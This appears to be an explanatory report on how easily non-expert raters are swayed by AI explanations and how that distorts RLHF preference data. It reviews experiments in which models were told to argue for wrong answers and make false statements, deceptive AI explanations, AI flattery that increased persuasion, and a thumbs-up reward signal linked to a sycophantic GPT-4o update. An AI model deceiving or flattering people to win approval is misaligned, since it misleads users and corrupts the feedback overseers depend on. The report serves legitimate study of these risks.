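# How easily non-experts are persuaded by AI explanations, and what that does to human feedback data

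## How human ratings train a model, and what it means to be persuadable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same question, record which one each person prefers, and adjust the model to write more answers like the preferred ones. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and it is still one stage in training commercial models.

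Raters, often called annotators or labelers in the literature, are the people who judge a model's answers. Many of them judge answers on subjects they have never studied. A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one, and a rater who cannot check the content has little else to judge by. If such raters are easier to persuade than domain experts (people with training and practice in the subject), their choices will reward persuasive answers as well as correct ones, and training will pass that preference on to the model. The evidence that they are easier to persuade is uneven, partly because researchers measure different things under the same name.

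### One preference pair, from rater to model

A survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. The model Flan-T5-XXL gave only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

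The rater chose well, since Ramaphosa succeeded Zuma in 2018. But the record would look identical if the rater had no idea who governs South Africa and just liked the longer, more careful answer. Preference data consist of records like this one, which contain a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice. Some developers also ask raters how strong their preference is. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) describes how Meta's raters for the Llama 2 model wrote a prompt, picked one of two answers, and marked how much better it was on a scale that ended in "negligibly better/unsure". Anthropic's early raters used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. According to a textbook by Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic reduced those ratings to a choice of one answer over the other before training.

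*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) outlines three steps that come next. If several raters judged the same pair, developers first combine their votes, for example by majority. They then train a reward model, which gives any answer a score meant to predict raters' choices. To build one, developers usually take a language model and replace the layer that produces words with one that outputs a single number. They feed it the South Africa pair along with many others and adjust it until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a rater prefers one answer. The formula uses only the gap, so a score has no fixed meaning by itself.

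A reward model might learn from the South Africa pair that Ramaphosa is the right name, that a full sentence is better than a bare name, or that a caveat about checking sources raises an answer's score. A single pair cannot distinguish between these lessons, and a large collection can do so only if the raters' choices do. If raters mostly favor the answer with the caveat, whether or not it is correct, then a reward model that scores caveats highly is working as intended, because it is meant to predict raters' choices.

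In the final step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model has replaced the rater, so whatever it learned applies to answers no rater compared. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments and hard training against it will exploit its errors. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train on the compared pairs directly, but Coyne points out that nearly everything that can be said about the raters' role still applies.

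Lambert stresses that a "chosen" answer is often not a correct one. The rater only preferred it to the alternative, and both may have been wrong. RLHF is also a smaller part of training than it was in 2022. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics, developers can reward correct results directly, and AI models now produce many of the ratings that people used to produce. Still, by Lambert's account, the leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Those data probably matter most where no program can check the answer, which is also where a rater's own knowledge matters.

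### Who does the rating

Crowd workers take rating tasks through online platforms or outsourcing firms. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it engages workers through "data work platforms" to choose between answers, evaluate safety, and try to provoke bad behavior from models.

Developers give these workers very different instructions. Coyne compares papers that three laboratories published in 2022. OpenAI's researchers wrote detailed instructions, settled hard cases in a shared chat room, and tended to turn away candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. DeepMind asked workers whether an answer broke specific rules, such as one against offering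 financial advice. Coyne does not report any laboratory selecting workers by testing their knowledge of medicine or law.

Agreement among raters is a poor substitute for such a test, because raters who all fall for the same smooth explanation will agree perfectly. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives agreement rates of 76% among OpenAI's raters and 63% among Anthropic's, compared with the 50% expected from choosing between two answers at random. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers which found that most methods sections did not include any agreement statistics.

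Google's contractors are the best-documented case of people rating outside their subject. OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans* quotes 2023 Bloomberg reporting that raters without specific expertise assessed answers about medication doses and state laws, with some deadlines as short as three minutes. Until December 2024, contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic could skip a prompt for Google's Gemini model if they lacked the expertise to review it. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, quotes the new guidelines: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked the knowledge, which could be useful if someone used it to discount the rating.

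Google says these ratings are external feedback that helps measure its systems but does "not directly impact" its algorithms or models, according to a statement that Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* takes from the Guardian. The ratings may still have an indirect effect. According to Slashdot's summary of WIRED's reporting, internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using human ratings to train an AI system to rate answers automatically. The summary also describes a "super rater" program that required a master's degree or a doctorate and typically drew writers, teachers and people from creative fields. A doctorate in literature makes someone a careful reader but not an expert on heart medication.

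Some raters are paid specialists who judge answers in their own field. *Inside the unseen operation to turbocharge Claude Code*, a *Business Insider* article, describes contractors with software engineering backgrounds who compared code from two models and chose the version they preferred, without knowing which models they were judging. The article also notes a wider shift at data-labeling platforms from generalist work to tasks that need field expertise or a postgraduate degree. The task is nearly the same whether an engineer chooses between two programs or a generalist chooses between two paragraphs on tax law, and in both cases the data records which one the rater picked.

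Ordinary users also rate answers, mostly without thinking of it as rating. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better, and visitors to Arena, a public comparison site, vote between answers from two anonymous models. The simplest rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a single answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes adding these clicks as a reward signal in training an April 2025 update of the company's GPT-4o model. Users get no rating instructions and are not screened. They are also at a disadvantage in judging whether an answer is correct, since people often ask questions they can't answer themselves.

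### Persuadability is a difference

Persuadability is how much an explanation raises the chance that a person accepts an answer. To measure it, a researcher shows some people only the answers and others the same answers with explanations, then subtracts the first group's acceptance rate from the second's. The researcher has to do this separately for right and wrong answers. The acceptance rate for wrong answers is called the false acceptance rate, so persuadability on wrong answers is the rise in that rate.

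Why insist on two numbers? Take two invented judges, Ana and Ben, who each assess a stack of answers with and without explanations.

| Judge | Right answers accepted, bare | Right answers accepted, explained | Wrong answers accepted, bare | Wrong answers accepted, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 85% | 40% | 55% |
| Ben | 70% | 85% | 40% | 25% |

Explanations raise Ana's and Ben's acceptance of right answers by the same 15 percentage points, so the two raters differ only on wrong answers. There, Ana's false acceptance rate rises by 15 points because she accepts more answers whether they are right or wrong, while Ben's falls by 15 points because he uses the explanations to spot errors.

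A single accuracy figure can hide this completely. Suppose Ana's judging habits stay the same while the share of right answers in the stack changes. If three in four answers are right, explanations raise her accuracy from 67.5% to 75%, and a researcher who looked only at that would report that explanations helped. If half are right, her accuracy is 65% with or without explanations.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real data. In the study, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right on 75% of the listings. Adding explanations raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rate at which they followed wrong advice also rose, from 60.0% to 62.3%, but that change was too small to distinguish from chance. Overall accuracy improved. However,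 the effect of explanations on following the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong cases, and Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. Because there were three times as many right cases as wrong ones, the experiment was also better able to detect an increase in following right advice than an increase in following wrong advice.

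Researchers who study human-AI decisions call following an AI's wrong answer overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) pairs it with under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection theory to split a person's behavior into discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad, and response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject it. In these terms, Ana's response bias shifted and Ben's discrimination improved.

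Ana's habit can be sensible for someone taking advice. *Beyond AI advice* shows that leaning toward acceptance improves a person's results when the AI is the more accurate of the two. The habit is much less useful in a rater, because developers collect ratings to learn something the model does not already get right. From a rater who approves any answer that comes with a good argument, they learn mainly which arguments sound good.

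### Knowledge, familiarity and time

Studies of "experts" and "novices" often fail to separate three things. The first is domain knowledge, which is training and practice in the subject of the answer. The second is familiarity with AI, which is experience of how language models behave, including how confident their wrong answers can sound. The third is the time and effort a person spends on the particular item.

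Raters' knowledge of a subject, their experience with AI and the effort they put into checking an answer can vary independently. A cardiologist may never have used a chatbot, while a programmer who uses one all day may know nothing about hearts but have learned to distrust a neat paragraph with a precise number in it. A nurse with three minutes per answer may do worse than a layperson with half an hour and a search engine. Mishra and colleagues measured knowledge of cars, familiarity with AI and general readiness to trust automated systems separately, and kept every listing on screen for at least 20 seconds. Many comparisons control these factors less carefully. If a study compares well-paid physicians with crowd workers on a fixed fee per item, a gap between the groups could come from medical training or from the physicians having read to the end.

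Fixing a lack of knowledge requires different raters, but fixing a lack of time requires a different pay scheme, which might be cheaper. In a survey of data workers by the CWA, an American union, more than half of those who worked to an estimated task time felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for, though that could mean training in the task's rules or knowledge of its subject.

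### Taking advice and rating answers

In most experiments on persuasion by AI, a person decides a case, such as a diagnosis or the price of a car, after seeing the AI's advice. In many of these experiments, the person also answers once before seeing the advice, so that the researcher can see whether it changes the answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the first answer already matches the advice, the researcher can't tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply agreed with it.

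Unlike a person taking advice, a rater has no case to decide, usually hasn't recorded an initial answer, and typically compares two answers instead of accepting or rejecting one. Raters may also be told to judge helpfulness, tone and safety as well as truth. A finding about advice therefore applies to feedback data only under certain conditions, and an advice experiment alone cannot show that those conditions hold.

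The most important difference is between judging one answer and comparing two. Suppose Ana sees a right answer and a wrong answer side by side, each with an equally good explanation. The explanations make her more willing to accept both answers, so much of the effect cancels out. Persuasion corrupts a comparison when the wrong answer has the better explanation, or the only one. A finding that explanations raise acceptance of all answers therefore applies quite directly to thumbs-up clicks on single answers, but only partly to pairs. For pairs, we need to know how often the wrong answer is the more convincing one.

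Correctness also has to affect the rater's choice. A rater who recognizes that an explanation is false may still prefer that answer because it is kinder or better organized, which damages the data without any persuasion. Study participants have to resemble working raters in what they know, how long they take, and whether they may look things up. Not having formed an answer first could help or hurt a rater's judgment, because someone who has committed to an answer has a reason to resist the explanation but also has something to compare it with.

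Finally, raters' mistakes have to lean in the same direction. If one rater falls for a bad explanation and another rejects a good one, a large enough pool averages out much of the damage. Some evidence suggests that rater inconsistency does not average out this way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and leaned in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Those raters were judging harm, where people also differ over values, and errors about a medication dose may well follow a different pattern.

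## Experiments on how explanations sway lay people

People often accept an argument without checking it. The best-known psychological account of when they do so is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the early 1980s. "Elaboration" is their word for thinking through the content of a message. People do this when they have both the ability and the motivation, for example when they know the subject, have time and care about the outcome. If they lack the knowledge, the time or the interest, they rely on cues that are easier to judge, such as the speaker's credentials or the number of arguments.

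Petty and Cacioppo's classic experiments varied how motivated people were to evaluate an argument. In a 1981 experiment with Rachel Goldman, college students heard a case for requiring seniors to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. When the exam was due to start the next year, the students' agreement depended mostly on how good the arguments were. When it was ten years off, their agreement depended more on whether the proposal came from a commission led by a Princeton professor or from a high school class. In a 1984 study, students with nothing at stake agreed more after reading nine arguments than after three, even if the arguments were weak.

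A rater given a stranger's question about tax law may have little motivation and little knowledge, and the model predicts that either one makes people rely more on surface cues.

### Knowledge has to be used

Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, compared 81 adults with no background in neuroscience, 22 students taking a neuroscience course and 48 experts. Everyone read short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation, and rated how satisfying the explanation was. One description, for example, said that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation gave a real reason for this, while a bad one only restated it. Some versions also mentioned brain scans or brain regions that were irrelevant to the logic.

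All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. But the novices and the students also found explanations more satisfying when they contained irrelevant neuroscience, especially when the explanations were bad. The neuroscience did not make bad explanations more satisfying to the experts. This is consistent with domain knowledge protecting people, although being satisfied with an explanation is not the same as believing an answer. Hiring raters with "some background" may not be enough, since a course in the subject did not protect the students.

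People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, probably because a familiar sentence is easier to process. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) tested whether this happens even when people know the statement is false. One of their false statements was that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Repetition made such statements seem truer even to participants who picked the right answer (a kilt) on a later test.

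The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Weisberg tested explanations and Fazio tested repeated sentences. Weisberg's experts had to evaluate an argument in their own field, which probably made them think about what they knew. Fazio's participants knew the relevant fact but often seem not to have used it. If so, a rater's knowledge improves the data only when the task prompts the rater to use it.

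### Explanations for right and wrong answers

Before chatbots were common, researchers had already found that AI explanations can make people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people classified reviews and answered law school admission questions with AI help. Explanations had this effect and did not improve the combined accuracy of person and AI. Many of the explanations were just highlighted words, however, whereas a language model writes an argument.

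Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested arguments of this kind on 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no style factual questions with help from "Theta", an invented AI system whose answers came from ChatGPT and Perplexity. Theta was right half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. The researchers told participants not to search the web themselves and never revealed which answers were right.

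Without sources, explanations raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Agreement with wrong answers started high because the researchers had kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible. The high starting rate also left less room for an increase.

The 4.6-point rise on wrong answers probably understates the effect of a competent explanation, because three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People agreed with 73.2% of wrong answers that had no explanation, 83.3% of those with a consistent explanation, and 69.7% of those with a self-contradictory one, averaged over the versions with and without sources.

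Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a seven-point scale. With an explanation and no sources, right answers scored 5.52 and wrong answers 5.51. Right answers with no explanation scored 2.58. Participants rated one response at a time, but a gap that large could easily lead people comparing two responses to prefer a wrong answer with an explanation to a right answer without one.

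Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people on material they could follow but mostly not check. High school graduates judged whether AI answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges were correct. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The participants were divided into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's raw reasoning trace (the working text it produces before answering), a summary of that trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, and arguments both for and against the answer.

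In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted more right answers when they saw a one-sided explanation or a reasoning trace, but their acceptance of wrong answers changed little. They accepted 60.4% of right answers with the answer alone, 74.0% with the one-sided explanation and 75.0% with the trace. For wrong answers, the rates were 54.2%, 58.0% and 54.0%. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the four-point gap between the first two rates amounts to about four judgments. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that one-sided explanations and traces make people accept answers regardless of correctness. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47.3%.

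Their data on helpfulness are more worrying for anyone who collects ratings. Participants said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 72.4% for the arguments for and against. But the group that saw both sides accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, the lowest share of any group. When people called a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and their judgments were correct only 55.8% of the time. If developers had asked these people which format was more helpful, the responses would have favored the one-sided explanation, even though people caught fewer errors with it.

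### Arguments for false claims

The explanations in those experiments came from models asked to justify an answer, and some were clumsy. Other researchers have studied explanations they selected or designed to persuade.

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 Americans rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true". After each rating, an AI system labeled the statement true or false, and participants could revise their rating. Half of the participants saw only the label, and the other half also saw a short explanation by GPT-3. About half of the labels were deliberately wrong.

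A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on the five-point scale, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. The label therefore caused most of the shift in belief for both false and true headlines.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest this may be because false claims are more novel or emotional. Another possibility is that honest explanations often confirm what people already think, which leaves less room for their ratings to change. The comparison was not preregistered, and it provides little evidence about whether lies are inherently more persuasive. The trivia material also had at least one flaw. A sample item in the paper labels "The black box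 in a plane is black" as true and an explanation about bright orange paint as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The effects described above come from the headlines, not the trivia.

GPT-3 could write only a sentence or two of passable argument. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that used GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 and let people talk to the models. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct.

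The third experiment, with 420 undergraduates, included a comparison close to the definition of persuadability. Some participants had the conversation, while others saw only a one-line hint with the adviser's answer. On the last question, the adviser always argued against an answer that the participant had got right, with an average confidence of 95%. Of the participants who saw only the hint, 17% switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had the conversation.

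On the four earlier questions, the adviser argued for right answers with some participants and wrong answers with others. For this experiment, the table counts only people who received no feedback on their answers, and only cases where they had disagreed with the adviser beforehand. The table also includes the two experiments on written explanations for comparison.

| Experiment | Comparison | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
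|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | No explanation, then explanation (no sources) | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer alone, then one-sided explanation | 60.4% → 74.0% | 54.2% → 58.0% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer alone, then arguments for and against | 60.4% → 67.7% | 54.2% → 46.9% |
| Jones and colleagues | Hint, then conversation | 25% → 81% | 32% → 48% |

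In every row, acceptance of right answers rose by more than acceptance of wrong ones, so explanations were of some use to lay people, who did not simply accept every answer that came with an argument. But one-sided explanations and conversations also raised the false acceptance rate, by a few points for a paragraph of text and by much more when a capable model could respond to objections. A rater reading a finished answer is closer to the paragraph case, and a rater who chats with a model before choosing is closer to the conversation case.

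The AI's advantage when arguing for the truth was larger when people were more confident in their own answers. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that this advantage was about one percentage point for people who had been 50% confident and about 17 points for those who had been 90% confident. People with no firm view were about as easy to talk into a wrong answer as into a right one. Raters working outside their subject are probably usually in this position.

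### Length, assurance and a good record

If people rely on cues, longer explanations should persuade them more even when the extra words add nothing. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, by Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2025), found this effect when participants estimated how likely an AI's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be correct. Participants overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident in the answers even though the answers were no more accurate.

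The wording of explanations also mattered. Models can have usable information about how likely they are to be right, but their default explanations often don't convey it. When Steyvers and colleagues rewrote explanations to match the model's own confidence, participants' estimates of its accuracy came closer to the truth, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Confident wording is therefore a useful cue when it tracks accuracy, but it becomes a problem when a model sounds equally sure of everything.

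A study of news labeling comes closest to a rater's job. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, paid 124 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label short news excerpts as left, center or right. Each worker labeled three excerpts, saw GPT-4o's label and explanation for each, and then labeled them again. The explanations were one sentence long for one group and three bullet points for the other.

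Workers changed 37 of 186 labels after the detailed explanations and 14 of 186 after the brief ones, so the odds of a change were about three times as high after the detailed ones. When workers initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its label in 32 of 76 cases after detailed explanations and 10 of 68 after brief ones. The two versions came from separate requests to the model, so the AI's label also differed between them for eight of the 60 excerpts. Excluding those excerpts hardly changed the result, though workers changed only 51 labels in total.

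Wang and colleagues compared the workers' labels with the political leaning that the site AllSides assigns to each publisher, because there was no true answer to check against. AllSides's ratings are a convention, and a fair reader could disagree with them. The workers matched 47% of these ratings both before and after seeing the AI's output. Their confidence rose by almost the same amount whether or not the AI's label matched the publisher's. They also agreed with each other more, and a standard agreement score rose from 0.18 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at agreement and confidence would have concluded that the labels had improved.

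A good track record also makes an AI more persuasive, but only if people can see it. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On a final question that they had been unsure about, an AI that had been right four times in a row convinced 95% of students, while one that had been wrong all four times still convinced 61%. In the fourth experiment, with people recruited online, GPT-5 convinced 90% after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. A perfect record made human advisers hardly any more persuasive, perhaps because they could not explain even the right answers very well.

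In that fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded participants 83% of the time when it first disagreed with them, compared with 50% for human advisers, so participants did not need to build up trust in the AI first. Jones and colleagues found that the AI succeeded more often in conversations where it flattered participants and less often where it appealed to authority. They did not assign these tactics at random, so it's unclear whether flattery worked or whether the AI flattered people who were already changing their minds. The result for authority doesn't fit the simple idea that people defer to credentials.

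### What made people reject wrong answers

Feedback on which answers were correct had the largest effect. Without it, an adviser's record made no detectable difference to how often it convinced people. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, on questions people were unsure about, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row convinced 89% and one that had been right four times convinced 90%. In the third experiment, where people started out confident and correct, the figures were 48% and 38% without feedback, a difference that could be due to chance, and 21% and 67% with feedback. Participants without feedback resisted many of the false claims as they met them but didn't conclude that the adviser was unreliable. A rater who has judged thousands of answers without ever learning which were correct is in the same position.

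Real sources helped somewhat. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources to a bare answer lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the answer was wrong, people got the question right only 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% of the time if they didn't, though people who click may also be more careful in general. All of the sources existed and were relevant, and most seemed accurate, so the benefit may not carry over to a model that invents citations.

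Adding an explanation also undid much of that benefit. When sources were already present, an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% back to 76.9%, a bigger rise than the 6.5 points for right answers. The experiment could not establish that this pattern differed from the one without sources. In practice, raters usually see an explanation alongside any sources, so 76.9% is the relevant figure.

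Visible flaws in reasoning also make explanations less persuasive. One of Theta's explanations claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. Several participants noticed the contradiction. The researchers found such contradictions instead of planting them, and the comparison involved only three questions, so part of the effect may come from those particular questions. Danry and colleagues found something similar with explanations whose facts, even if true, did not support the AI's label. When the AI wrongly called a headline true, people believed the headline 0.35 points less after reading these explanations than after reading logically valid ones. People can catch both kinds of flaw without knowing the subject, but a smooth, valid argument from a false premise is much harder for a layperson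 to fault.

Giving people the case against an answer may help for the same reason, since it supplies objections they could not have come up with. The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% in the study by Palod and colleagues suggests this, but the difference is small, about seven judgments in a hundred, and should be tested in a larger experiment.

### What lay samples cannot show

Some of these studies asked participants how much they knew, and those who said they knew more were not harder to persuade. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly, but the AI persuaded them just as often. People who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, which fits the elaboration likelihood model. Danry and colleagues found that people who called themselves knowledgeable about a headline believed false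 ones slightly more after a deceptive explanation.

Expertise may still matter. Only 3% of the self-ratings in the study by Jones and colleagues were "advanced", so the comparison was mostly between people who knew little and people who knew a bit more. Danry and colleagues suggest that the self-ratings in their own study may partly reflect overconfidence. Having the right answer at the start did help. Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI's success rate fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence among people who were initially correct, but only from 83% to 77% among people who were wrong. Confidence alone is a poor guide to who is right, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect.

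Other experiments deliberately removed differences in knowledge. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, and Palod and colleagues recruited people who could follow the problems but mostly could not solve them. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of an explanation, but researchers cannot tell from these results how the effect changes as knowledge increases. Experts might notice a false premise that a layperson would miss, but they might also find a technical argument more convincing because they understand it, or trust their first impression and read less closely. To find out, researchers have to show experts and non-experts the same wrong answers with the same explanations.

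## Experiments that compare experts with non-experts

Hardly any experiments have given experts and non-experts the same right and wrong answers, both with and without explanations. In most, the two groups do different tasks, nobody sees the answers without explanations, or the explanation is only a colored patch on an X-ray.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, and tested 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students on photographs of skin. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, and news coverage presented it as evidence that expertise protects people from persuasive AI. The results support fairly well the claim that lay people are vulnerable, but those for physicians are harder to interpret.

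### Lay people judging moles

The lay participants took a short tutorial on the warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and irregular borders. They then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, with help from an image classifier. The researchers picked the images so that the classifier was right on ten and wrong on two for every participant.

Everyone saw the classifier's prediction and its confidence. One randomly chosen group saw nothing else. A second group also saw a heatmap of the regions that mattered most to the prediction, a third saw similar photographs with the same label, and a fourth read a few bullet points by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's prediction, right or wrong, and asked it to explain the reason to a lay person rather than make its own diagnosis.

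The table shows how far accuracy moved, in percentage points, once people saw the AI's output.

| What lay people saw | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

There were only two possible answers, so anyone who got a case wrong after wrong advice had given the classifier's answer. The right-hand column therefore also shows the rise in false acceptance. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation raised acceptance by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and 6.5 points when it was wrong. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own, but the explanations significantly widened the gap in accuracy between cases the classifier got right and cases it got wrong (p = 0.032).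 This is decent evidence that written explanations made lay people follow the classifier more closely, but weaker evidence for the exact size of either effect.

GPT-4V seldom invented symptoms. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that "the shape of one half does not match the other half." Benign moles can also be asymmetrical, but someone who learned the warning signs ten minutes earlier is unlikely to know how much weight to give asymmetry.

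Three dermatologists also graded the explanations. When the classifier was right but they thought the explanation was poor, lay people still gained about 9 points more from written explanations than from similar images, and about 11 points more than from heatmaps. This did no harm in those cases because the answer was correct, but it suggests that people were responding to something other than the quality of the reasoning. Xu and colleagues note that their prompt, which told GPT-4V to be brief and list only criteria it was certain of, may have made the explanations sound more confident. Many commercial chatbots sound similarly confident without such a prompt.

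### How often the AI has to be right

Written explanations raised lay people's overall accuracy by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. That result depends heavily on the classifier being right five times in six.

Let *p* be the share of cases the AI gets right. If the effects in the table stay constant, the bare prediction changes accuracy by 8.6*p* − 14.6(1 − *p*) points, and the written explanation changes it by 13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*). The explanation is better when its extra benefit on right cases outweighs its extra damage on wrong ones:

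4.8*p* > 6.5(1 − *p*), which gives *p* > 6.5 / 11.3, or about 58%.

Below that point, lay people do better with the prediction alone than with an explanation added, and they may do better still with no AI at all. By the same arithmetic, the prediction alone lowers their accuracy when the AI is right less than about 63% of the time, and the prediction with an explanation lowers it when the AI is right less than about 61% of the time. With an AI that is right half the time, accuracy would fall by 3.0 points with the prediction alone and 3.9 points with the explanation added.

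The calculation assumes that people don't become warier of a worse AI. They might if they could see its mistakes, but raters usually get no feedback, and the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people without feedback hardly adjust.

It is also realistic for an AI to be right less than 58% of the time. The classifier used in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) had performed well on its laboratory test images, but it was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from a hospital (57%). Language models are far more accurate than that on most everyday questions, but developers can learn the most from ratings on questions where their model still often fails.

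### Why physicians' accuracy barely fell

When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy changed by at most about two points in each of the four formats. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, calls expertise "a firewall."

But the physicians had a different task from the lay people, who chose between two options. Physicians saw photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses in ranked order, with autocomplete from a list of 445 conditions. Most cases came from four diseases, including Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma, that doctors tend to diagnose less accurately on dark skin. Without AI, physicians put the right disease first in 11.5% of cases and anywhere on their list in 16.1%, while lay people chose correctly in 69.7%.

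Wrong advice lowers accuracy only when people would otherwise have answered correctly. Suppose a physician diagnoses a Lyme rash as ringworm, then switches to psoriasis after the AI incorrectly suggests it. The physician has accepted a wrong answer, but the accuracy score stays at zero. In the lay task, every switch to a wrong answer lowered the score. Unchanged accuracy among physicians could therefore mean that they recognized the AI's errors, or that they swapped one wrong diagnosis for another. To tell which, researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

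The physicians were also slow to adopt the AI's correct diagnoses. After seeing its output, they put the correct disease first in about 33% of cases, while the AI was right in about 79%. So even if all of their correct answers came from cases the AI got right, they ranked its correct diagnosis first in at most 42% of those cases. By the same calculation, they included it anywhere in their list of three in at most 75%. Physicians seem to have often added the AI's suggestion as a second or third possibility. This is a sensible way to use advice and doesn't lower the score when the advice is wrong, but a rater choosing between two answers can't do it.

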